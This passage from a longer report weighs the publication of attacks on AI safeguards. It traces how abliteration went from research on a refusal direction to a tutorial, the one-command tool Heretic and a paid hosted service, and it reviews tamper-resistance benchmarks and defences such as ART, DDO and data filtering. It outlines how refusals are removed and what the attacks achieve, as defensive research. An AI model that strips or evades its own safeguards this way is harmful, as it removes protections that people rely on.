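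The paper's general advice needed no new code either, and an evaluator could follow all of it without knowing how to break TAR. The appendix has a checklist for designers: repeat each attack with different random choices and report the worst result, use well-tested software, state which attacks the safeguard is meant to resist, look for side effects, and be cautious about claiming that a model has unlearned anything.

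Readers needed the improved attack's settings to confirm that it worked nearly every time, and so did designers who wanted to try it on their own safeguards, as some later did. The team could have published only the success rate and given the details to those designers and the ICLR reviewers. Researchers without the right contacts would then have had to trust the result or develop their own version. A determined group could probably have developed its own version in weeks, since the paper had already shown that the original attacks sometimes succeeded. Withholding the settings would have hindered research somewhat and protected almost nobody when anyone could download the unprotected Llama 3 for free.

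The case for full publication would have been weaker if a developer had used TAR on a much more capable model and never released the unprotected weights. The repeated tests would still have been enough to show that the claim was wrong, and the developer would have needed to know about them urgently. A dependable method for recovering the missing knowledge would have added little to that warning but would have been the part of the paper most useful to an attacker.

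## From a published finding to a one-command tool

Few people seem to have used the published code for breaking TAR. Abliteration also began as a research project with public code, but it spread to people who could never have followed the research. Less than two and a half years after the first announcement, a company was renting out a capable model without refusals for $20 a month. Abliteration started as an attack on ordinary refusal training, which many users wanted removed, so its history shows how widely an attack can spread when people want it.

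### What the researchers found in 2024

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 chat models from four developers, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each one, refusal depended on a single pattern in the model's internal activity. Suppressing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results are good evidence that the pattern causes refusals and doesn't just accompany them.

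The team then made the change permanent by editing the weights. On a test of 159 harmful requests, the attack success rate for six of the models was 61 to 84 percent under the more favourable of two test conditions. Under the other condition, it was as low as 4 percent for the largest Llama 2 model. Scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics mostly changed by no more than the margin of error, but the edited models did consistently worse on a test of truthfulness.

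Those success rates are no better than what the Palisade teams had already achieved by fine-tuning, as far as anyone can compare results from different tests. The new method was more convenient because it needed no further training and no examples of harmful answers. The Palisade teams had kept such examples private, but attackers no longer needed them to get past ordinary refusals.

The researchers were trying to work out how a model produces a refusal, not to build an attack, and they saw the edit as confirmation that they had understood it. They first described the work in April 2024 in a post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which linked to a working demonstration, so the attack was at the fourth level of disclosure from the first day.

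Other people used the finding almost immediately. The abliterated Llama 3 that Volkov described was public by early May, before the team had finished its paper.

### A tutorial, then a program

On 13 June 2024, Labonne (2024) explained the method to a general technical audience and shared code in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a post on Hugging Face's community blog. He credited Arditi's team. He accepted that refusals were "crucial for preventing misuse" but complained that they made models less flexible. More than 900 readers have since upvoted the tutorial.

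The tutorial came out five days before the researchers linked their full paper from the April post, and about six months before they presented the paper at NeurIPS. By then it was too late for the conference to restrict the details. Labonne's readers still had to be comfortable running and adjusting code, but they didn't need to understand a research paper. The tutorial therefore helped the less skilled attackers in the competent fine-tuner tier.

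The next large step came fifteen months later with Heretic, a program by the German developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates its GitHub page to 21 September 2025, and nine days later the page had one star. In his description, *Heretic*, Weidmann credits Arditi's team and some later work from 2025, and promises that the program will remove a model's "censorship" completely automatically. It makes the choices that previously required a skilled person, while trying to keep the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

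A user only has to type two lines, and the process can take a few minutes, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by NPR. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and now takes a laptop costing about $400. He overstates the earlier difficulty, since a competent fine-tuner could do it in 2023 for under $200, and he understates the cost of hardware for the largest models. But he is right that the work now takes less skill. The law firm Akerman similarly says that the research had been public since 2024 and that the program Heretic removed the need for specialist knowledge.

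*AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a May 2026 test in which Alice and the Financial Times used tools of this kind to remove the safeguards from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The altered models then answered questions about poisons and card fraud.

### Renting a model without refusals

Heretic's users still need a computer powerful enough to run the model. A hosted service removes that requirement too, because the company runs the altered model on its own machines and customers send requests over the internet.

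Abliteration.ai, a company incorporated in March 2026, sells such a service from $20 a month. Mills dates the launch to September, but the company must have been preparing for some time, because it had already announced the second version of its large model on 31 August, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That version is GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Z.AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3 only that month, after the safety checks and staged access described earlier. Those precautions didn't delay the stripped commercial version for long.

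The choice of model matters because GLM-5.3 is much more capable than any model Arditi's team studied. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts when Anthropic tested it. In separate tests, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

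In the July 2026 Combating Terrorism Center article, Hadley had imagined a stripped model of this class running "as a hosted service from a permissive jurisdiction". About a month later, such a service was running from the United States. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities with no oversight. 商傳媒 notes that the US government's voluntary pre-release checks do not cover open models, and that no federal policy requires developers to build in safeguards.

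Unlike a downloaded model, a hosted service has an operator, who can block requests, close accounts or receive a court order. Abliteration.ai uses some of this control. It says its models will not write sexual material about children or text about self-harm, but it leaves the rules on most other subjects to the customer. Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers businesses logs and policy settings. The page also advertises that the company retains no data by default, which would make it harder to notice a customer planning an attack.

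Mills writes that the company's models have produced code for stealing passwords and instructions for growing dangerous pathogens. Mills doesn't say who ran those tests or whether anyone checked that the instructions would work.

Closing this company would not end the trade, because other providers also sell access to models stripped of their safeguards. At least one reseller distributes its customers' requests among several of these providers and switches automatically when one is unavailable.

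### Why people say they want these models

Some of the demand comes from people whose ordinary work sounds dangerous, such as soldiers, who could reasonably regard a model that refuses their questions as broken. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) gives the best-measured example. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate military questions that veterans of the US Army and special forces helped to write. The worst model flatly refused 98.2 percent of them. The researchers then ran Heretic on a military version of OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, and the share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points.

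Security teams have a similar complaint, because they need help with attacks to test a company's defences. Abliteration.ai lists them among its intended customers, along with people who moderate online platforms, generate training data, do machine-learning research or work for defence agencies. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) describes the service as useful to security teams but also as a source of new misuse risks. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate a possible terrorist attack.

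Few of these uses require a public tool. An army or a security company could get an altered model through a gated release, or hire someone to fine-tune one. Those who need a tool anyone can run are individuals, small firms, and people who object to refusals on principle.

Weidmann was one of them. He compared AI models to search engines and disliked that "a very small set of entities" decided what was acceptable. He also thought that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, they would stay powerful forever. Ovadya and Whittlestone had raised a milder version of this concern about restricting research. This argument about political power is serious, and it doesn't depend on stripped models being harmless. But it has to be weighed against the harm they can cause, and Weidmann's answer about criminal users, that "AI models are tools", doesn't do that.

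### How far it has spread

Nobody has a complete count of altered models or of the people using them. The available figures measure different things. Some come from Hugging Face, one from GitHub, and one from the huihui_ai account on Ollama, a service for downloading models to run on a personal computer.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original stripped models on Hugging Face, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 | 10a Labs |
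| Abliterated models on Hugging Face, 2024 | About 600 | Michigan Public |
| Abliterated models on Hugging Face, May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Michigan Public |
| Models with any of three labels for missing safeguards, July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Stokel-Walker |
| Stars for Heretic on GitHub | About 44,000 | GitHub |
| Downloads of one abliterated model from Ollama | 672,800 | huihui_ai |

The tenfold rise in abliterated models since 2024 is meaningful, even though Hugging Face as a whole also grew. The May and July 2026 figures are hardly comparable, because the July figure includes models labelled "uncensored" or "heretic" as well as "abliterated". Uploaders choose these labels themselves. Some altered models have no label, and some labelled ones may be copies of each other in different formats. 10a Labs tried to separate originals from copies, which probably explains most of the gap between its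 figure and the others.

Weidmann claimed that people had made about two thirds of such models with Heretic. If that share applied to the July total, it would be around 4,300 models. He had an obvious interest in the number, and some of those models' makers would have used the older code if Heretic hadn't existed, so the share overstates how many models exist because of the tool. The jump in producers that 10a Labs counted after Heretic appeared is better evidence that it brought in new people.

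44,000 stars is over 700 times the 59 that the index of research software recorded for TAR's original code. People can star a project out of curiosity or alarm and never run it, but a difference that large probably reflects how many people wanted each project.

Download counts are the closest thing to a measure of use, but they don't show how many people use a model. The count can be too high because one person may download several of the Ollama model's six sizes, and automated systems download models too. It can also be too low, since one person can share a downloaded file with many others.

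None of these figures measures how many people do harm, and NPR found only anecdotes. Several people said on social media that they had used abliterated models to make pornography, which is legal in many places. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, but the claim is unverified. On a criminal forum, one user recommended Heretic to another who wanted help with scam calls, which shows that criminals have heard of the tool.

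Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, has recorded more than 30 real AI-assisted plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths. That total isn't limited to models stripped of their safeguards, and NPR notes that people have planned violence with popular chatbots that still had theirs. A would-be attacker who gets what he wants from an ordinary chatbot doesn't need Heretic, so we can't use the total to measure how much abliteration contributed.

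The counts may also overstate what users get. Hadley writes in the Combating Terrorism Center article that abliteration gives uncertain results on the largest models and can make them perform worse, although somebody has demonstrated it on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. The uploader of one altered GLM-5.3 reported that it still refused 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Many of the thousands of models on Hugging Face are probably poor, and many are small.

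### Whether anyone could take the tool back

Weidmann stopped work on Heretic in November 2026. *В Индии найден мертвым создатель инструмента для снятия ограничений с моделей ИИ* (2026), on the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, reported his death on 2 December. The project continued without him. By early December a successor, *Vinay-Umrethe/heretic*, was public on GitHub under another programmer's account, described as a tool for reducing flattery and clichéd writing as well as removing refusals.

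Weidmann had made this easy by publishing Heretic under a free licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it, and by keeping a duplicate on a second hosting site. In the spring he told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available even if Hugging Face removed abliterated models.

The tool could easily stay available because its author wanted it to and nobody seems to have asked the hosting sites to remove it. A researcher who regretted releasing a similar program could delete the original page and ask others to delete theirs, but the licence would still allow everyone with a copy to keep sharing it.

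Losing the maintainer could gradually make Heretic less useful, because developers keep changing how they build models and a program that nobody updates will eventually fail on new ones. The successor shows that someone was willing to take over, but they may not keep up the work for years. Even without updates, Heretic would still work on the models it already handles.

Hosting sites have more influence over finished models than over the tool. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November Stokel-Walker found that the account that had posted it was still offering another abliterated GLM-5.3 to anyone who accepted some conditions, and that other accounts were advertising models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the others up. Its policy bans models designed to break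 into systems or write malicious code, and removing a model's refusals does not by itself show that it was designed for either purpose.

Uploaders can easily evade a policy based on stated purpose by renaming their models. The policy might still reduce casual misuse, because fewer people will find a model with a dull name. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Transformer that determined criminals can strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering a stripped model to everybody. Arditi told Transformer that he felt "a bit torn" about these models.

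### Was there really no new risk?

In the April 2024 post, the team considered whether publishing the method was a good idea and concluded that it did not introduce new risk, for two reasons. Researchers had already shown that a little fine-tuning could cheaply undo the safety training of open-weight chat models, although the team conceded that its own method was "even simpler and cheaper". The developers of all the models in the study had also published versions without safety training. The team hoped that the result would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models and encourage better safeguards.

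The first reason was sound for competent fine-tuners. They already had the procedure that Yang and colleagues published, and a cheaper method saves them very little.

But "somebody can already do this" does not imply "this adds no risk", because the risk depends on how many people can do it. People who found the old method too hard may be able to use a simpler one. The team's concession therefore mattered more than the post suggested, since the method's simplicity made it easy to teach in a blog article and then to automate. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, each repackaging moved the Goldilocks zone down to people with less skill, until almost anyone could pay a service to do it.

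The second reason held for the 13 models in the study, though turning a model without safety training into a helpful assistant takes some skill. It doesn't hold for all open-weight models. OpenAI, for instance, released its two open-weight models in 2025 only in their finished form, and people have since run Heretic on them. Looking at which models are exposed today is also a poor way to judge a method that will work on next year's models.

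The researchers had thought about this. In the paper's introduction, they call the consequences of attacking current chat assistants "modest" and warn that harm could grow dramatically as models become able to act in the world. That is a good reason to study weak safeguards early, but also a reason to doubt that the risk of publishing should be judged by the models of 2024. The method was later used to remove refusals from GLM-5.3, a model that could write working exploits.

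It is much less clear what Arditi and colleagues should have done differently. The Palisade teams could announce that they had removed Llama 2's refusals and keep the procedure to themselves. But Arditi's team had found that refusal depends on one internal pattern, and any competent reader who learns this can guess how to remove it. Leaving out the demonstration might have delayed such readers by a few days. To delay them longer, the team would have had to keep the finding secret, and other researchers would have lost one of the clearer results about how a language model works inside.

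If the team had kept the method secret, someone else would probably have found it within a year or so. This is a guess, based on the several earlier groups that the same post describes as doing closely related work. Zou and colleagues had found a similar internal signal for harmfulness in 2023 and used it to make a model refuse more often. Rimsky and colleagues had tried to turn refusals off with a related signal, but it didn't work when the model had to write out its answers. That failure is some evidence that the step was not obvious.

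Without abliteration, somebody might have built a one-command tool around fine-tuning instead. People wanted one, the computing cost almost nothing, and one person could have collected the necessary data and shared it with everyone. NCITE research cited by NPR found that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those stripped of safeguards by other methods. This shows which method people use now that the paper exists, but it doesn't show that fewer people would have found a way without it.

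So the post's claim that publication added no risk was wrong, but the added risk could be small. People who had no part in the research caused most of the drop in required skill, and the largest single drop came with the release of Heretic, 17 months after the April post. Weidmann had more choice than Arditi's team, because he could have withheld a finished program without hiding any knowledge from science. Researchers have since tried abliteration on TAR and on SEAM, another tamper-resistant safeguard, or designed defences against it, but they could have done this work from the 2024 code.

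## Published attacks as tests and as material for new defences

Supporters of publication expect other researchers to test existing safeguards against a published attack and then use it to build better ones. By late 2026 several teams had done both. Readers can check their papers to see which parts of an attack defenders used and whether models have become any harder to tamper with.

### Nine kinds of tampering against 21 models

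*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) combines nine kinds of tampering in one public program and tests them on 21 open-weight models. Eight of the nine are forms of fine-tuning, and two of those use harmless data to imitate a business that weakens a safeguard by accident. The ninth changes the model's internal activity while it runs.

For each pairing of model and attack, the program tried 40 versions of the attack. It kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. An automatic grader scored each answer between 0 and 1 according to how fully, specifically and convincingly it met a harmful request. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and quick trials on two much larger models gave similar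 results.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering and released. One of them, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. The other four mostly didn't help. The team also rebuilt seven published defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

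Qi and colleagues had already shown much of this for TAR and RepNoise. The shared suite adds a fair comparison between defences. By the team's count, the designers of four earlier defences had used no test in common, so readers couldn't tell whether one defence was stronger than another or had only faced a weaker attack. The automatic search also makes it harder to repeat the mistake of TAR's designers, who relied on single runs of each attack, which made TAR look stronger than it was.

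A common standard can also correct results that exaggerate an attack's harm. When the team dropped its limit on how much ability a model could lose, some models looked extremely harmful but were nearly useless. Qwen3-8B's general test score, for example, fell from 59 to 18 percent. Such a model may agree to every request but give little useful help, and a developer who saw only its harmfulness score might abandon a sound safeguard.

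Designers can also use the suite to tune a defence before releasing it. When the team tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, one model's harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. But the full-strength attack still broke every version of the two defences they tuned, with harmfulness scores of at least 0.82.

Research on image classifiers went through the same stages, according to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026). A 2018 attack paper showed that faulty tests had made a family of defences look strong, and in 2020 researchers adopted standard sets of attacks. The 2026 paper also describes a kind of error that no set of attacks would catch. With the same attack, prompts and defence, the defence showed a significant benefit in three cases out of four or in none, depending on which text the testers let it read during scoring.

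So far, the team has used TamperBench only on safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. It can also test safeguards that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but the team left that for later. This is the most important gap, because a failure of the knowledge safeguards would matter most.

### Tampering as a measuring instrument

Prompting a model shows only how it behaves as released, so testers can learn more about what it could do by tampering with it. Zora Che and colleagues argued for this kind of testing in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists that paper among several works arguing that a model that withstands many different kinds of tampering probably lacks a harmful ability rather than just hiding it. Such evidence would also be useful for closed models, since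 developers can tamper with their own models before deciding how to protect them.

Che and colleagues also compared existing defences. According to O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, resisted tampering best in that comparison. TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning and damaged the model's other abilities, as it had in the tests by Qi and colleagues.

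In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) tried to reduce tamper resistance to one number. They attacked each model by fine-tuning it for 500 steps and tested it every 100. At each test, they multiplied what they called safety, the share of hazardous-biology questions the model got wrong, by what they called capability, its average score on three general tests. A model that got 70 percent of the hazardous questions wrong and 60 percent of the general ones right would score 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The final score is the area under the curve of these products over the whole attack.

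Multiplying prevents a model from scoring well by becoming useless. Measuring throughout the attack also gives credit for delay. A model whose safeguards last 400 steps can end up in the same state as one whose safeguards fail at step 50, and a test that measured only the end state would rate them equally.

TAR scored lowest of the 11 models tested, at 0.145 or 0.161 (the paper gives both figures). The top model, Microsoft's small Phi-3, scored 0.358. TAR's average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8 percent of the hazardous questions correctly. Random guessing would have got about 25 percent right, so TAR probably often failed to give a usable answer.

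The single number is convenient for spotting a broken model but less good at measuring resistance. A capable model with no special protection can outrank one built to withstand tampering, as Phi-3 did. Small differences also mean little, because the researchers used only 100 questions per test. For example, a Llama model with one of the published defences scored 0.321, and a slightly later, undefended Llama model scored 0.316.

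Dahlgren and Muhamed adapted their attacks from the ones that TAR's designers, Tamirisa and colleagues, had used to test it. Because those attacks were published, an independent team could reuse them to show that TAR did more damage to the model than its designers had recognised.

### Attacks that skip the fine-tuning

Designers of tamper-resistant safeguards mostly test them against fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune at all. They tried abliteration and prefilling, which require little compute and no training. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer so that it begins by complying.

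They used both methods on TAR and on SEAM, a safeguard that trains a model so that fine-tuning it on harmful material also damages its general abilities. An attacker who doesn't fine-tune the model avoids that damage. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that three versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered before and after abliteration, on three public tests.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
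|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

Across all the protected models in the study, the attacks raised success rates from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. Prefilling alone did much less than abliteration, although it worked better on smaller models.

These figures count a request as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the attack worked on it. This is realistic because someone who has the model on a private machine can try them all. With only ten versions, chosen in advance by testing them on other requests, the team still reached about 85 percent of the full success rate on average.

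TAR usually resisted attacks better than SEAM, but it's hard to know by how much. The model protected by TAR answered 29 percent of the HarmBench requests before any attack, so the small rise on that test isn't evidence that TAR is strong. The paper also gives two figures for TAR on HarmBench under the full search, 33 percent in one table and 77 percent in another. In a later experiment on BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded 83 percent of the time against TAR and 98 percent against SEAM, a much narrower gap than the table above shows. TAR also damaged the model more, cutting its general knowledge score from 68 to 47 percent, while SEAM cut it to 63 percent.

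Abliteration had been public since April 2024, before either safeguard appeared, but nobody tested it against them until Kuo and colleagues did in 2026. So publishing an attack, even with working code, doesn't ensure that the next safeguard's designers will test against it. A shared suite of attacks might help, because a designer who runs the whole suite doesn't have to think of each attack separately.

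Kuo and colleagues then used abliteration to build a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). In every round of training, they abliterate the model, measure how readily the abliterated model produces harmful answers, and adjust the weights to make it worse at producing them. They borrowed the idea of training against a simulated attack from TAR. On a small Gemma model with ordinary refusal training, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 93 to 49 percent. Adding ART to TAR lowered the rate from 76 to 55 percent. ART alone also made the Gemma model refuse 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none.

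The best combination on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was TAR with ART. Abliteration succeeded against it 67 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for ordinary refusal training, and fine-tuning succeeded 43 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent. This is a real improvement, but the safeguard is still unreliable.

To build ART, the team needed to know how abliteration works in enough detail to run it thousands of times, and they learned this from the published idea. They did not use Heretic, and the paper describes their own short version of the procedure.

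### A decoy for Heretic

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a different defence against abliteration, called DDO. Abliteration begins by comparing a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find the pattern behind refusal. DDO adds a strong unrelated signal that appears mainly on harmful requests. The comparison picks up this decoy, so the attacker removes it and leaves most of the real refusal mechanism in place.

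One run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, while the defences the team used for comparison take one to 15 hours of training. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, in percent. The last column shows the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the model answered. For Heretic, the figure is the worst result in 200 attempts.

| Defence | Harmful requests answered after ordinary abliteration | After Heretic | Harmless requests answered, no attack |
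|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | 94.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 1.1 | 24.0 | 95.6 |
| LAT | 6.8 | 82.3 | 20.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 98.4 |
| DDO | 1.8 | 18.0 | 91.6 |

The Heretic column is good evidence that a packaged attack tool can help defenders. LAT and ReFAT nearly stopped the form of abliteration that researchers usually test, but Heretic still succeeded against them more than 80 percent of the time. Muhamed and colleagues note that earlier work had not tested these defences against Heretic. Running it was quicker than writing their own automatic search, and it showed how the defences perform against the program that attackers actually use.

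Heretic was much less important for building defences than for testing them. DDO's team simulated ordinary abliteration while designing the decoy, so they needed only the published idea. RepBend, which resisted Heretic far better than DDO did, came out in 2025, before Heretic existed. DDO's main advantage over RepBend is its lower cost.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested an attacker who looks for the refusal pattern again after each removal, for up to eight rounds. The attacker's highest success rate was 65 percent against DDO and 58 percent against RepBend. The DDO figure comes from a variant that spreads its decoys more widely, which weakens protection against a single-round attack. The 18 percent and 65 percent figures are therefore for different versions of DDO, and a developer would have to choose between the versions.

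DDO also assumes that the attacker doesn't fine-tune and can't get the original model, so it could help only if a developer applied it before a model's first release. Even then, a competent fine-tuner could probably get around it, since the designers don't claim that it stops fine-tuning.

The team described the repeated attack, which was new, and released code for testing defences. They argued that the attack was a natural extension of public methods and that its defensive value outweighed the added risk. They did not release altered models or recipes for removing safeguards by fine-tuning. Their account gives readers more to judge than the two-sentence ethics statement in the paper that broke TAR.

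### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents that contained terms associated with biological threats. Their stronger filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9 percent in the final one, including a lot of harmless biology. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

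The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant scientific text, whereas other teams had undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms, and their attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing time, because the research dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would need more expertise.

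Adding circuit breaking made it harder for a filtered model to use dangerous information from the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly learned from published attacks that earlier safeguards had failed, which gave them a reason to intervene during the original training instead of afterwards. They also left TAR out of their comparisons, partly because Qi and colleagues, and Che and colleagues, had found it weak and damaging in tests. An announcement with credible results would have been enough for both decisions. The team needed more detail to show that its own attack was severe, and an appendix compares that attack with the settings reported in ten earlier papers. The team released its code, models and training data, but withheld the documents it had filtered out.

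Casper and colleagues report that one version of filtering was ineffective when researchers applied it to OpenAI's open-weight model. They conclude that filtering can be durable when it covers a whole scientific field, but seems weaker for narrow topics and for general behaviour such as rudeness or refusing requests.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) directly challenged *Deep Ignorance* 14 months after it appeared. Domenic Rosati, whose own safeguard RepNoise had failed in the 2024 attack, led the team. They took the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien's team had released and rewrote some of the weights in an equivalent form before fine-tuning. This left the models' answers unchanged but affected how fast they learned, and it required almost no resources.

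With the rewriting, the filtered model answered 69.3 percent of its training questions correctly after fewer than 300 steps, compared with 58.5 percent without the rewriting and 68.9 percent for the unfiltered model. On questions that the models had not trained on, the rewriting raised the filtered model's score from 45.3 to 54.0 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for the unfiltered model. The rewriting therefore removed all of the advantage of filtering on the training questions and more than half of it on the other questions.

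The method also worked in reverse. The team rewrote the unfiltered model to learn more slowly, which lowered its score on new questions to 42.7 percent, slightly below the filtered model's original result. A developer could do the same to make an ordinary model look tamper-resistant without removing anything from it.

The experiment by Rosati and colleagues doesn't establish the claim in their introduction that the earlier resistance was simply an artefact of how the weights happened to be written. They ran a short attack three times, with results that varied by several points, while O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned for up to 10,000 steps on a different kind of material. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit the conclusion to these runs and accept that filtering can still be useful.

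Their mathematical result is better supported. They prove that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in one training step. For example, a model might have a single adjustable number, by which it multiplies its input. The input is always 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the input itself. If a developer releases the model with the number set to 0, it always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the task. One training step can change the number to 1, and after that the model is always right.

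To certify a safeguard, a developer would therefore have to prove both that the dangerous information is absent and that there is a limit on how quickly an attacker could put it back, whichever equivalent form of the weights the attacker chose. Designers could use this guidance without any code. The team promised to release its code and data on publication.

This attack also added little risk, because O'Brien's team had already published the unfiltered model alongside the filtered one, and both were weaker than other public models of their size. Rosati and colleagues needed both models for their comparison, so the correction depended on the defenders' openness, as it had with TAR.

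Designers have continued to work on the original training stage. *DETER* (November 2026) presents a method for suppressing chosen abilities during that stage. To test the method, the paper first tunes the attack, then measures how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to make the model match one trained without filtering. This is closer to what Qi and colleagues had asked for than testing against a list of fixed attacks.

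### Whether the defences repay the risk

None of these defences protects copies of models already in circulation, so the benefit depends on developers adopting them for new models. O'Brien and colleagues note that several large developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but that none has explained precisely what it removed or how it evaluated the result. The tests of ART and DDO used models that were already public. So far, the published attacks have led to better research, but only to the possibility of safer releases.

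Critics of publication can also object that the next attack will break the next defence. Each defence discussed here already fails against at least one attack, often one that its own designers tried. These defences can still stop less skilled attackers. DDO cut Heretic's success rate by about four fifths, and many of Heretic's users could not devise a way around it. But that protection lasts only until someone more skilled uploads a copy without the safeguard. That would probably take longer if they had to restore filtered knowledge than if they only had to remove ordinary refusals.

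The public suites raise a more direct problem. A TamperBench user names a model and a list of attacks, and one script runs the attacks and searches for the settings that do the most damage. This is close to the fifth level of disclosure, and it gives a competent fine-tuner know-how that might otherwise take weeks of trial and error to acquire. The limitations that Hossain and colleagues list concern the suite's coverage, not misuse.

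The suite probably adds little risk for the safeguards it has tested, because Heretic and the 2023 recipes were already public. That would change if someone extended it to a capable model whose developer had kept weapons knowledge out and had never released an unprotected version. The suite's designers made it easy to add new attacks and invite others to do so. An automatic search for settings that restore weapons knowledge would help evaluators, but it would also give attackers with suitable data what they lacked. The maintainers could keep the framework public and leave that attack out.

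It's impossible to know how much slower the defenders would have been if the attacks had been kept secret. They might have managed with private sharing, because the field is small. Stephen Casper worked on TamperBench, *Deep Ignorance* and the study by Che and colleagues. Aashiq Muhamed worked on both TamperTest and DDO, and Virginia Smith on both DDO and ART. People this well connected could have exchanged attacks by email, but researchers outside the circle might never have learned that the attacks existed.

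## Partial release: the H5N1 flu papers and gated AI artefacts

A gated release lets anyone apply for the details, which is supposed to make them available to researchers who lack personal connections. The best-documented attempt to set one up was in biology. In 2012, officials tried to build a vetting system while two papers on bird flu waited for publication.

### Two papers and a request to remove the methods

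H5N1, a strain of bird flu, rarely infects people and doesn't pass easily between them. But of the 615 people with confirmed infections by February 2013, 364 had died, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported that they had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent theirs to *Nature*.

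The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, whether the journals should publish the papers. The board deliberated for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

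Board members gave their reasons in an article in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Before the H5N1 papers, nobody had known whether the virus could ever spread between mammals, so the result alone gave governments a reason to prepare. The board feared that the methods would help a person, an organisation or a government make such a virus. It was unanimous and called its advice unprecedented in the life sciences. The advice resembled the lower levels on the five-level scale of disclosure, at which researchers announce a result but withhold the methods.

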